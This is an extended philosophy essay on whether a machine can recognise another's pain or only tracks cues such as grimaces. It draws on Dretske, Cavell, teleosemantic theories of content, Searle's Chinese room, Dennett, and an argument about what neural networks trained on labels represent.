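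Edith Stein agreed with Scheler that we don't infer what others feel, but she thought his account made empathy too much like ordinary perception. On her view, however well I understand your experience, I don't live through it as you do. If I did, I would be you. A. J. Ayer made a related point about telepathy, which he thought was no better than the telephone as a way of knowing another's experience, because any experience I came to have would be mine and not yours. So neither a machine nor a nurse can share a patient's pain, but recognising pain doesn't require sharing it. Stein's account does require awareness of the other as someone with their own perspective on the world, which a list of facial movements doesn't provide.

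### Is this behaviourism?

Chihara and Fodor (1965), in *Operationalism and ordinary language*, accused Wittgenstein of "logical behaviorism", the doctrine that Putnam attacked with the super-spartans. They read him as offering only two ways a wince could justify saying that someone is in pain. Either the wince is a criterion of pain, or we have found that winces and pain go together. We can't inspect other people's pains to establish the correlation, so on this reading the wince has to be a criterion.

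Chihara and Fodor reply that we could also justify claims about what people feel and think in the way physicists justify claims about particles they detect but cannot observe directly. Physicists rely on the simplicity, plausibility and predictive success of a whole system of explanation. A child learning to talk could acquire a similar system for explaining what people do by what they feel and think, through training or because the capacity is innate.

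Wittgenstein denied that "pain" means crying. When a child learns to say "It hurts", he suggested, the words replace the crying and don't describe it. His defenders add that they are not reducing pain to movements, because expressive behaviour is more than mere movement. The super-spartans are still hard for them to explain. We can make sense of a stoic's silence because other people do cry out, but in Putnam's stricter community nobody shows pain or admits to it, so it's hard to say what the criteria for pain would be.

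If Chihara and Fodor are right, pain is hidden in roughly the way that particles are. Physicists can think about particles, not only about the tracks in their detectors, and a machine could in principle represent pain in a similar way, as part of a theory of why patients behave as they do. The objector would then ask whether the machine has a theory in which pain explains anything, or only many correlations between faces and labels. But treating pain purely as something that explains behaviour arguably leaves out how it feels, which is also Gomes's complaint about the unspoken theory.

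The philosopher Pierre Jacob makes a similar charge against more recent defenders of direct perception, who hold that we can see some of a person's goals and emotions in their behaviour. Jacob argues that if the behaviour is all there is to see, they are behaviourists. If it isn't, nobody can understand the goal or emotion from behaviour alone, and the observer has to make assumptions about the context. Tears of grief, for example, look much the same as tears from chopping an onion. Defenders can reply that perception itself uses context, without reasoning. Either way, Jacob's argument counts against any machine that sees only faces. Giving the machine the patient's history would help, but an objector using Lurz's recipe can add that history to the list of observable grounds.

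### Seeing that someone is in pain

In *Perception and other minds*, Fred Dretske (1973) defends the idea that we perceive what others feel, but does not claim that feelings are visible. He distinguishes seeing someone's pain from seeing that they are in pain, and argues that philosophers have confused what is visible with what is knowable. We can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. In the same way, Sally can see that Tom is angry even though only his clenched fist and red face are visible.

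According to Dretske, Sally knows that Tom is angry only if, in the circumstances, he would not look angry to her unless he were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the reliability condition. Whether it is met depends on the observer as well as the situation. Tom's wife may be able to see that he is angry when a stranger looking at the same expression could not.

A machine could meet a version of Dretske's condition, which rules out false alarms but doesn't require every pain to show. The detector on the ward of 100 patients doesn't meet it, because six people who are not in pain set it off. On a ward where nobody would grimace except from pain, the detector would meet it, even if it still missed the four patients who hurt without grimacing. Engineers might also get closer by tuning a detector to a single patient, which would put the machine in roughly the same position as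 Tom's wife.

Reliability isn't enough, though, because for Dretske, seeing that Tom is angry involves believing that he is. A smoke alarm might sound only when there is a fire and still have no beliefs about fires. Dretske's condition explains what turns a belief about pain into knowledge, so it doesn't settle whether a machine has a state about pain at all. He addressed that question separately, in a theory of content based on function and learning.

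Dretske's account also assumes that other people are conscious. In his summary of the article, he writes that if we understand human beings to be conscious, then seeing that there are people on the bus is a way of knowing that there are other conscious beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we can know what another person feels but only presume that they have a mind. Quassim Cassam, who combines Dretske's distinction with McDowell's idea that behaviour reveals the mind, thinks we can know both.

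The people who install a pain detector presume that the faces it analyses belong to living people who can feel pain when they point the camera at patients rather than at dolls or cartoons. A detector trained only on patients' faces might well return "severe pain" for a mannequin with its eyebrows lowered as if in pain. Engineers could add a second program to check that the face belongs to a living person, but that program would also rely on cues.

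### Responding to pain

Stanley Cavell doubted that our basic relation to other people is a matter of knowledge. He agreed with the sceptic that criteria can't prove that someone really has an experience. He thought that criteria instead settle what counts as pain, as opposed to an itch or a bad mood. Wittgenstein had written, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", and Cavell understood that attitude as acknowledgement. When we treat someone as a being who can suffer, we are responding to them, not discovering an extra fact about them.

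Acknowledgement also depends on the other person, who has to express what they feel. Cavell thought the sceptic worries about whether he can know other people but overlooks that they have the same problem with him. On Cavell's view, the sceptic's doubt partly disguises a fear of not being understood by anyone.

If Cavell is right, we should ask how a machine responds to a patient before we ask what information it holds. An alert that brings a nurse to the bedside is a response, and so is a pump's release of morphine when the patient's brow drops. But the pump would respond in the same way to an actor pretending to be in pain. Cavell's acknowledgement is directed at the person and involves taking responsibility for how one treats them. To decide whether the pump's response is directed at the patient or only at the lowered brow, we need to know what the response is about, and Cavell does not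 offer a naturalistic account of that.

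## Can an account based on function and learning meet the objection?

A state's function can help determine what it is about, even where covariation cannot. This is the central idea of teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function that selection or training has given it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most defenders of these theories explain functions by their history. For example, hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood and natural selection favoured them for it. Nobody had to intend this, so explaining content by function doesn't presuppose meaning or understanding.

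Teleosemantics explains error by the fact that a thing can fail to perform its function. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state whose function is to occur when an infant is hurt keeps that function when a recording of a cry triggers it, and on that occasion the state is false.

This doesn't yet tell us whether a state represents the cue or something further that the cue indicates. Dretske's example was a kind of marine bacterium containing tiny magnets, which pull it towards magnetic north and so down to oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate local magnetic north. Past bacteria benefited from both, because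 they found the sediment by following the magnetism, so their history doesn't by itself settle which function the magnets have. A pain detector that relies on grimaces raises the same difficulty, because its function could be to indicate pain or only grimaces.

### From the cry to the infant

Imagine a monkey whose infant cries when hurt. The cry triggers a state in the mother's brain that makes her run to pull the infant away from whatever is hurting it. Only the sound can trigger this state, so a good recording would also make her run.

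Ruth Millikan's theory starts from how the mother uses the state, which her hearing produces and the system controlling her movements responds to. The state's content is the condition that explains how such responses succeeded on the past occasions that led natural selection to favour them. Running to an infant helped when the infant was in trouble, not when it was merely making a noise, so the state is about the trouble. It doesn't have to be a reliable sign of trouble. Even if four cries in five were false alarms, the state could still be about a hurt infant, provided that the rescues did more good than the wasted trips did harm. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) similarly uses the behaviour of monkeys that hear an alarm call to determine what would make the call true.

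For creatures with both beliefs and desires, Papineau explains desires first. A desire is for whatever effect led selection or learning to favour it. A belief is true, roughly, in the conditions that guarantee that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If the mother wants her infant to stop hurting, the belief that makes her run over is true when the infant is hurting and she can stop it. If she only wants quiet, the belief is true whenever running over will produce quiet, even if the infant is only hungry. On this theory, what an observer believes about a cry depends partly on what the observer wants.

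Dretske's 1988 theory appeals to learning within a single life. Suppose the mother had to learn to run to her infant. The cry now produces a state in her that makes her run, but we also have to explain how that state came to control her running. According to Dretske, it did so because it indicated something and acting on it brought rewards. The state then has the function of indicating whatever explains why learning gave it this role. If that was the infant being hurt, the state is about the infant being hurt.

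Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, raises a dilemma about the word "indicated". If it means a perfect correlation during learning, a mother whose infant sometimes cried from hunger while she was learning can't have acquired a state about its being hurt. If a looser correlation is enough, the state also indicated crying, hunger and danger. All of these correlated with the rewards to some degree, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

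Millikan's theory does settle what a state is about, but it can seem to attribute content too generously. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, who like seeing red and climb a hill every morning to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the kimu's sensitivity to red for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the state red produces in a kimu is about the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

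A monkey could be like a kimu. Suppose she hates the noise and picks up her crying infant because this usually stops the crying. Her ancestors' infants survived because picking them up also got them off the thorns. By Millikan's reasoning, her state is about an infant in trouble, yet she would be just as satisfied if the infant lost its voice. A theory that separates recognising pain from tracking cries ought to distinguish her from a mother who would keep looking for the thorn after the crying stopped.

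### Where the learning is heading

Dretske had proposed in 1986 that learning could solve the problem. If a creature can go on learning new cues for the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues for its state to be about. He saw that just giving the bacteria a second cue, such as dim light, would not help, because their state could then be about "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske later stopped requiring the ability to learn new cues for content in general, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether it solves the problem is controversial. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of error that he wanted.

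Buckner thinks Dretske was closer to the truth in 1986. On Buckner's version, a state is about pain if the creature can detect some of its mistakes and correcting them tends to make the state a better indicator of pain. The state's content is the limit towards which these revisions converge, even if the creature never reaches it.

Buckner sets out four features of such a state. In the case of pain, when the creature learns a new sign of pain, it should be able to combine that sign with others in at least some new situations (integration). It should also learn some new signs because they indicate pain (flexibility). It may be unable to learn some signs and may always make mistakes (fallibility). There need be no exact point at which its state starts to be about pain (graduality).

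An account of concepts must allow for mistakes by people as well as animals. Buckner cites an experiment by David Landy and Robert Goldstone in which irrelevant changes to the spacing of symbols affected undergraduates' judgements about whether equations were valid, even among students who had scored well in algebra. If having a concept required applying it correctly in every setting, these students would lack the concept of equality.

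The ward of 100 patients illustrates the theory. The original detector fired at every grimace, which gave six false alarms and four misses. A learner that replaces it predicts that anyone in pain will flinch when a nurse turns them and settle after morphine. When the six people who grimaced at a bitter taste do not flinch and the four with still faces do, the learner revises its rule to include posture and heart rate.

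Suppose that all 36 of the grimacing patients in pain lie stiffly, but only one of the six who grimace without pain does. Three of the four missed patients also lie stiffly and have a racing pulse, and no other patient shows that combination. The learner now fires when someone lies stiffly and either grimaces or has a racing pulse. It fires for 40 patients, 39 of them in pain, and misses one patient in pain. Its state now matches pain in 98 cases, up from 90, and matches grimacing in 92, down from 100.

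The claim that the system tracks grimaces cannot explain this change. The original system detected grimaces without error, so it had no mistakes to correct. A learner improving at detecting grimaces would benefit from a better view of the face, but not from a pulse reading.

The sceptic can reply that the learner now tracks "stiffness together with a grimace or a racing pulse", which matches its state in all 100 cases. A description like this will always be available, but it will be out of date once the learner revises its cues again. It identifies the cues the learner uses today but doesn't explain why the learner added heart rate rather than, say, the colour of the blanket. Buckner argues that explanations in terms of particular cues don't even have the right form to explain why a creature acquired those cues.

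The sceptic has a better reply, which is that the learner is tracking flinching and settling, since it learned of its mistakes from them. Whether this is right depends on what the learner does when these signs mislead it. A patient who has had a muscle-blocking drug will not flinch, however much it hurts. If the learner can learn from other evidence to discount the missing flinch, then it treats flinching as only one sign among others. If it always treats flinching as the final test, then its state is probably about flinching.

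### Do grimaces matter for their own sake?

The direction of learning also depends on what the creature needs. Grimaces might matter to it only as signs of something else, as gaze matters to Buckner's chimpanzees, or they might matter for their own sake, as the effort of lifting a stone does.

Facial expressions of pain seem to be more like gaze. Unlike crying, a lowered brow across the room doesn't keep anyone awake, and a nurse who learned that a patient's grimaces came from a facial tic would stop worrying about them.

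But a grimace can matter as a sign of something other than pain. A child may watch a parent's face for anger, and a hospital manager may want patients to look comfortable when visitors arrive. The manager might learn to track facial expressions themselves rather than anything they indicate. So we need to know what an observer would count as a failure before we can say what the observer's state is about. A further question is whether training can give a machine needs or functions of its own.

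The mother who only wants quiet has no reason to learn signs of silent suffering, such as a limp, but the other monkey does. If the first learns anything, it will be better ways of predicting noise. Buckner's theory can therefore give their states different contents, even if both monkeys respond to exactly the same sounds today and have the same evolutionary history.

### Learning from failed predictions

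Buckner defines a state's content as whatever property the state is systematically likely to indicate better, in the creature's environment, if error-correcting learning changes it at all. In 2014 Buckner left it fairly open how a creature would detect its own mistakes, and the later essay proposes that it does so by prediction.

This would be circular if the creature had to know what its state was about before it could tell that the state was wrong. Buckner uses a plastic duck to explain why it doesn't have to. A creature that mistakes the decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and when it finds neither, it gives more weight to quacking in future. It has compared its expectations with simpler things it can already detect, so nobody had to tell it that there was no duck. Likewise, our learner on the ward only needs to expect a flinch and fail to see one.

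Buckner excludes learning in which an outside teacher marks each answer right or wrong, since the teacher would then supply what the theory is supposed to explain. On this theory, a creature that cannot learn from its mistakes also lacks this kind of content. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets, however often they turn out not to be flies, has at most a simpler kind. A pain alarm whose settings can never change seems to be in the same position, even if it is very accurate.

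A learner can have a state about pain well before it can detect pain well. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". Buckner holds that her concept was already about cats, because experience was very likely to teach her the difference. By the same reasoning, a beginner who takes every grimace for pain could already be making mistakes about pain.

Buckner denies that a state's content can go beyond what the creature could learn to tell apart at its best. This limit matters for pain, because a learner that lived only among Putnam's stricter super-spartans, who never show or admit to pain, would have nothing to learn from unless it could use something like a brain scan. A person might still be able to wonder whether the super-spartans were in pain, and that thought would need a different explanation.

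### Three tests for pain

Buckner's 2014 paper suggests three kinds of experiment on whether animals represent seeing, and each has a counterpart for pain.

The first is to see whether the learner can use a new cue. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner tested this with ravens in 2016. Ravens hide food more quickly when a rival is watching. The experimenters trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that a person had hidden. Each raven then hid food in a room with an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. It behaved much as it did when a rival was visible, although there was no gaze to detect. Some sceptics remain unconvinced, but a similar experiment with chimpanzees had a similar result.

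For pain, we could let a learner discover that patients with sweating palms tend to flinch when a nurse turns them. We would then show it a patient with a still face and sweating palms, a combination it was not trained on, and see whether it predicts that morphine will help. If it does, it is treating sweat and grimaces as signs of the same thing. But that thing could be fear, which also makes people sweat, so the experiment would have to include frightened patients who are not in pain. Failure with one cue would show little, since the learner may just be bad at using that cue.

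The second test reverses a cue that the learner already uses. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson suggested "looking glass" environments, in which the usual connections no longer hold. Our learner could spend time on a ward where a drug makes comfortable patients grimace and patients in pain keep still. If it kept treating grimaces as pain despite repeated evidence, this would support the view that its state is about grimaces. If it stopped, this alone would prove little, because simple conditioning can also weaken a response that is no longer rewarded. The result would be more impressive if the learner still relied on posture and pulse, used the reversed rule for faces on that ward, and returned to the old rule elsewhere.

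In the third test, the learner must combine information from separate sources. In Buckner's version, a chimpanzee gets one view of an enclosure that shows the barriers that could block a rival's gaze and another that shows the food. It never sees both at once, and must work out which food the rival cannot see. In a hospital, the learner might first read charts that list which patients have had a muscle-blocking drug, and then see the patients' faces and heart rates without the charts. If two patients have still faces and slightly raised pulses, but only one has had the drug, a learner that uses faces as evidence of pain should be more worried about the drugged patient, because the drug would keep that patient's face still with or without pain.

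A rule linking drug, face and pulse would not easily explain success on the first attempt, because the learner would never have encountered the three together. Such success would suggest that the learner uses each as evidence for something else, but injury or distress might fit the results as well as pain does.

If a machine passed all three tests, "it only tracks grimaces" would be a poor explanation, though a sceptic could always propose a longer list of cues. On Buckner's theory, the longer list is a serious alternative only if it also predicts which cues the learner will add and drop next. The theory therefore answers the covariation argument by identifying a natural fact, the direction of learning, that could make a state about pain rather than its signs. There is still dispute about how specific that fact is.

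### Pain, injury or need for help?

A state can be about something beyond the cry without being about pain. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) follows the philosopher Karen Neander in describing a ladder of possible contents. A frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Similarly, the monkey tracks cries in order to track pain, pain in order to track injury, and injury in order to track her infant's need for help.

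If we apply Millikan's theory strictly, the mother's state seems to be about injury or danger more than pain. Ancestral infants survived because their mothers dealt with thorns and bites, and relieving the pain alone would not have saved them. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that Millikan's theory can rule out causes that are too close to the animal, such as light on the retina, but cannot choose between several properties of the same event that all contributed to success. The infant's condition is such an event, since it is at once painful, harmful and in need of attention.

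On Neander's own theory, a state in a sensory system is about what the system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes cannot respond to whether something is nutritious, so the frog's visual state is not about nutritiousness. The monkey's case is different because pain helps to cause the cry. Neander adds that if a system responds to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, the state is about the more distant one. The monkey's state would then be about the pain rather than the sound, but the same reasoning might imply that it is about the injury that caused the pain.

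Learning may do better than evolution here, because pain and injury sometimes occur separately. A patient with a deep cut under local anaesthetic has an injury that does not hurt, while a patient with a migraine is in pain without a wound. If the learner treats the numb cut as a false alarm and the migraine as a case it should have caught, its state is coming to represent pain. If it does the reverse, its state is coming to represent injury. A hungry infant who is not in pain could similarly help us distinguish pain from need. Each of the three tests should include cases like these.

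Some creatures may never respond to the difference. Bergman argues that we should then accept that the content is indeterminate, much as there may be no exact number of hairs that separates bald people from the rest. Philosophers disagree even about which answer a correct theory should give about the frog, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is right. On this view, the mother's state could be about more than a cry without being definitely about pain.

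Bergman does not think this indeterminacy extends to human beliefs, because people use their beliefs in inference. A nurse can reason that a wound is serious but numb, and so needs stitches but no morphine. This reasoning requires separate thoughts about injury and pain. A machine that used a single state for both would at best recognise something in between, and might send morphine to the patient with the numb wound.

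### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have a more basic objection. They accept that functions can explain how a creature responds to things in its environment and how its responses can fail, but they deny that this gives the creature states that are true or false. The "hard problem of content", as they call it, is to explain how natural facts could produce such states. In their view, content depends on social practices, in which people make claims and hold each other to them. If they are right, a monkey could respond to its infant's pain without representing the infant as being in pain.

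Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two demands in this objection. The first is that a contentful state must be capable of being true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that adding a function to a correlation can't give a state this capacity. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's account relies instead on how evolution has shaped the system that sends an animal's signal and the system that responds to it to work together. The signal is true if the condition that the response requires is present, and false if it isn't. Smoke, by contrast, correlates with fire but isn't false when there is no fire.

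This also allows a signal to be true by luck, as when a random misfire in the monkey's brain sends her running just as her silent infant steps on a thorn. Mann and Pain challenge critics to say what else truth requires. If the critics have no answer, Mann and Pain suspect that the two sides agree about how the animal works and disagree only about whether to use the word "true".

The second demand is that a contentful state must represent its object in a particular way. A person can think about Venus as the morning star without realising it is also the evening star. Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to account for this, because they think Millikan can explain such cases without appealing to different ways of representing the same thing.

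That reply is less satisfying for pain recognition. Suppose the identity theory is true and pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. A machine state that referred to that firing would refer to pain, but it might represent the pain only as electrical activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleosemantic theories generally aim to explain what a state refers to, not how the state presents it. They may therefore explain how a state could refer to pain without explaining how it could represent someone *as* being in pain, if this means more than referring to the right condition.

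*The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2015) offers a way to describe much of what animals and people do without appealing to content. A child learning to ride a bicycle comes to feel what each turn requires, and can do better or worse without having a true or false thought about it. On this account, a mother could be responding skilfully to her infant's situation. We could still ask whether she responds to its pain or only to its crying, but the question would not be about what her mental state represents.

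### Is this enough to count as understanding?

Someone who accepts all of this might still feel that the account offers something lesser under the same name. Buckner recalls a joke about a diner who orders lobster and gets a squashed cockroach, which the waiter suggests they call "lobster". Tyler Burge similarly complains that teleosemantics attributes representations to plants and bacteria, whose behaviour biologists can explain without them. Buckner's theory is less open to this charge because it requires error detection and flexible learning, which bacteria with internal magnets lack.

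The account still requires much less than most people mean by understanding pain. A learner could get better at detecting pain for years without knowing that pain is an experience, or that people usually want it to stop. It might not even have a concept of itself or other people as having experiences. Buckner can reply that a learner's state may be about something the learner knows little about, just as people thought about water long before anyone discovered its chemistry. But those people knew what water was like to drink and wash in. A learner that knows pain only as whatever causes certain cues knows less about pain than they knew about water, and the theory does not specify how much more it would need to know.

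## Can a machine be given states that are about pain?

Anyone who wanted to build the self-correcting learner in the ward example would have to decide where the intentionality, or aboutness, of its states would come from. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic intentionality (also called "original"), which a system has regardless of how anyone interprets it, from derived intentionality, which users and interpreters supply. The word "pain" on a hospital monitor has derived intentionality. To recognise pain, a machine would need states that are about pain regardless of how the staff interpret them.

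### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that a program can't supply original intentionality. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to hand out when certain other shapes come in. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the incoming shapes "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle concludes that any aboutness its symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. If the incoming shapes described a screaming patient, he might hand back the characters for "severe pain, give morphine" without knowing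 that anyone was hurt.

Some critics say that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, the philosopher Ned Block replies that Searle would be an English speaker unknowingly running a system that understands Chinese.

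The "robot reply" matters more for pain detectors, because they have cameras. In this reply, the computer is inside a robot that can see and act, so its symbols have causal links to the world. Searle responds by again imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its arms, but he doesn't know this and is still following rules.

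The operator's ignorance in Searle's robot case seems to prove less about what the robot's states are about than about whether it understands. On theories such as Millikan's and Buckner's, what a state is about depends on its history, its use or the direction of its learning, and nobody could discover these by looking at symbols from inside the robot. The robot's state might therefore be about a patient's pain even though the operator doesn't know it. Searle would deny that the robot understands anything, but understanding may require more than having states that are about something.

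Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine. He allows that an artefact with the brain's causal powers could think too, but he doesn't specify which powers those are. In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) objects that Searle also rejects every behavioural test, so nothing an AI system did could convince him. Allen concludes that no experiment could settle the question.

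### Is any intentionality original?

Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction Searle relies on. We take what Dennett called the "intentional stance" when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, as when a chess player says a program wants to protect its queen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a strategy that assumes nothing about what the program is really like. Dennett also claimed, more controversially, that there is no deeper fact behind the successful predictions, even when we make them about people.

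He gave the example of a drinks machine built to accept US quarters and then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. The quarter-balboa is now the right coin and the US quarter is a dud, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Something similar would happen to a pain classifier if a hospital sold it to a drama school that used it to grade students on how well they acted being hurt. An actor's grimace, which would have been a false alarm on the ward, would now be a correct detection.

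Most philosophers would agree that the drinks machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett thought the same was true of people. Suppose you build a robot to carry your sleeping body safely through four centuries, and it forms plans you never foresaw. Dennett argued that if the robot's intentionality derives from your purposes, then ours derives from natural selection, which built us as "survival machines" for our genes. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. One difference between the cases supports the reply. The robot's maker has thoughts about what the robot is for, but natural selection has no thoughts, so it can't give us intentionality in the way that hospital staff give it to a word.

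If Dennett is right, a machine recognises pain to the extent that treating it as a recogniser of pain helps us predict what it does. Treating a classifier with fixed settings this way helps little, because we can already predict all of its outputs, including its mistakes, from the rule "it fires at lowered brows". It does help with a learner that keeps adding cues, because we can predict which cues it will add next by assuming that it is trying to detect pain. Dennett and Buckner could therefore agree about both machines and still disagree about whether there is a further fact to discover.

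### A recipe for thought

Dretske accepted Searle's point about programs but treated it as an engineering problem. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (1994), he points out that a recipe for cake can't list a cake among its ingredients. Likewise, a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretation of the machine, because that interpretation already consists of thoughts.

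This rules out the simplest method, in which the designer stipulates what a state means. An engineer can decide that an output means "severe pain", rather than something about the brow, because the engineer can already think about pain. But all of the content comes from the engineer, who could just as well have decided that the output meant "heavy rain".

A sensor's link to the world is purely causal, so it satisfies Dretske's condition. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out his argument, which uses a compass as its example. A compass indicates magnetic north but not the habitat of polar bears, even if they live there, and it wouldn't point to polar bears in a zoo. Beliefs are selective in a similar way, since someone can believe that Peter Parker is a student without believing that Spiderman is. Dretske concluded that a compass has a simple kind of original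 intentionality, which needs no interpreter.

The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that anything selective in this way has intentionality. Allen cites an example from W. V. Quine, which still works with the current count of eight planets. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven. Replacing "eight" with "the number of planets" turns a true statement into a false one, even though the example has nothing to do with minds.

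A sensor link alone doesn't make a machine's state about pain, because a camera is linked to a lowered brow at least as closely as to the pain behind it. A bare causal link also can't explain how a state could be mistaken. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, this is why Dretske added natural functions to his account.

Allen suggests comparing what animals and machines can do before trying to define intentionality, much as chemists examined samples of gold before they understood atomic structure. One thing to compare is whether a representation controls behaviour. In a thermostat, both the tension of a metal coil and the expansion of the plastic case vary with temperature, but only the coil switches the furnace. Another is biological function, which even acacia trees have on Millikan's account. When antelope eat an acacia's leaves, the tree releases a gas that makes neighbouring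 trees produce more of a poison.

A more demanding test is whether a system can treat its own states as misleading. A thermostat can't tell whether its coil has moved because the room is cold or because someone has twisted it. Allen reports anecdotal evidence that vervet monkeys may do better. Low-ranking males treated an infant less aggressively when they could see its mother watching. After a few experiences with a one-way mirror that hid her, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. A pain detector wired to a morphine pump would control behaviour, but it would fail this test if it couldn't tell a calm face from a paralysed one.

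### The labelling argument

Training can give a state something to get wrong. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with labels that people have supplied and adjusts the connections to reduce the differences. But this leads to an argument that the network can't get as far as pain:

1. In training, an output counts as an error only if it differs from the label.
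2. Where the label and the patient's pain disagree, training therefore pushes the network towards the label.
3. If training gives a state a function, its function is to match whatever training pushes it towards.
4. Therefore the network's state is about the label, such as what a rater would write, and not about pain.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a similar problem. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but this kind of training would not penalise the answer because it matches what people write. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, similarly argues that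 these models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed, and do not directly represent the world.

The ward of 100 patients shows how labels can lead a network away from detecting pain. Suppose the rater labels patients as in pain if they grimace and as pain-free if they do not. The labels are then wrong about the six patients who grimaced at a bitter taste and the four who hurt without grimacing. Training on these labels would push a network that detected pain perfectly towards the wrong answer in those ten cases, but it would not change a network that already matched the rater.

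If the labels are patients' own reports, the network learns to predict what patients would say. When a stoic patient clenches his jaw in severe pain but scores it two out of ten, the network is trained to match a clenched jaw with a score of two. In Putnam's stricter community, where nobody admits to pain, every label would be zero. Even so, an honest report is a direct effect of the pain and doesn't depend on an observer's opinion.

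A network trained on observers' scores learns to predict what a rater would write, which includes the rater's opinion. If nurses underestimate pain, the network learns to underestimate it too, and training penalises it for being more accurate than they are.

Labelling video by a known painful stimulus may avoid relying on opinion, but the labels can still be wrong about pain. If an experimenter heats volunteers' arms and labels each stretch of video by the temperature, a volunteer with a numb arm is labelled as being in pain, and a volunteer with a headache is labelled "no pain" whenever the heater is off. Training on these labels pushes the network towards facts about the heater, which concern what causes nociception and not what anyone feels.

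Engineers could combine these labels, since they tend to be wrong in different cases. The volunteer with the numb arm will report no pain, and a nurse may notice the stoic's clenched jaw. If a network used a single internal state to predict reports, observers' scores and stimuli, there would be some reason to think that the state was about their common cause. A common cause would explain why the labels tend to agree, which their average doesn't, so there is a reply to the objection that the state is about the average.

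### Does the label hide the pain?

Step 3 of the labelling argument leaves out what causes the labels. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that what counts as success for a habit depends on what made the habit persist. The frog's habit persisted because it caught flies, or food, not because it caught small dark things. Many language models are trained further by having people compare answers, and an algorithm then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Williams argues that false answers become less likely at this stage because they are false, so the model can acquire the function of giving true ones. Similarly, if a nurse writes "severe pain" because the patient is in severe pain, the pain shapes the network through the nurse's label.

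However, the nurse's opinion shapes it too. People who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw", and a nurse who was fooled by an actor would keep rewarding "severe pain". The training history includes the pain, the nurse's judgement and the written label, and it doesn't obviously favour any of them. Buckner's appeal to the direction of learning would settle the matter against pain, because with more training from the same nurse, the network would get better at predicting the nurse.

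The best reply to the labelling argument is that people also learn the word "pain" from others' corrections. A child falls over and howls, and a parent says, "That hurts, doesn't it?" The parent is judging only from the fall and the howling. If learning a word through correction made it mean only what the correctors would apply it to, the child's word "pain" would mean "what my parents call pain". It doesn't, so learning from other people's judgements can't by itself prevent a state from being about pain.

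The child does have advantages over the network. She feels pain herself and can protest that the knee her parents are fussing over doesn't hurt. She can also discover that her parents were wrong about someone else, for example when a brother they accused of faking turns out to have a broken wrist. If her own experience of pain is what matters, better labels won't help a machine that has never felt any. If the independent evidence matters instead, engineers could give the network data on which patients flinched when a nurse turned them and which settled after morphine.

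*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) distinguishes a system that inherits the effects of past corrections from one that new evidence can still correct. A classifier with frozen settings may benefit from the care nurses took with its labels, but evidence from new patients can no longer correct it. Reynolds adds that a state's content doesn't depend on whether it can still be corrected. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a program that has only learned what such reports look like. On this view, a frozen classifier would be less trustworthy, but its state could still be about pain. Buckner's theory is stricter, because it ties content to the ability to learn from mistakes.

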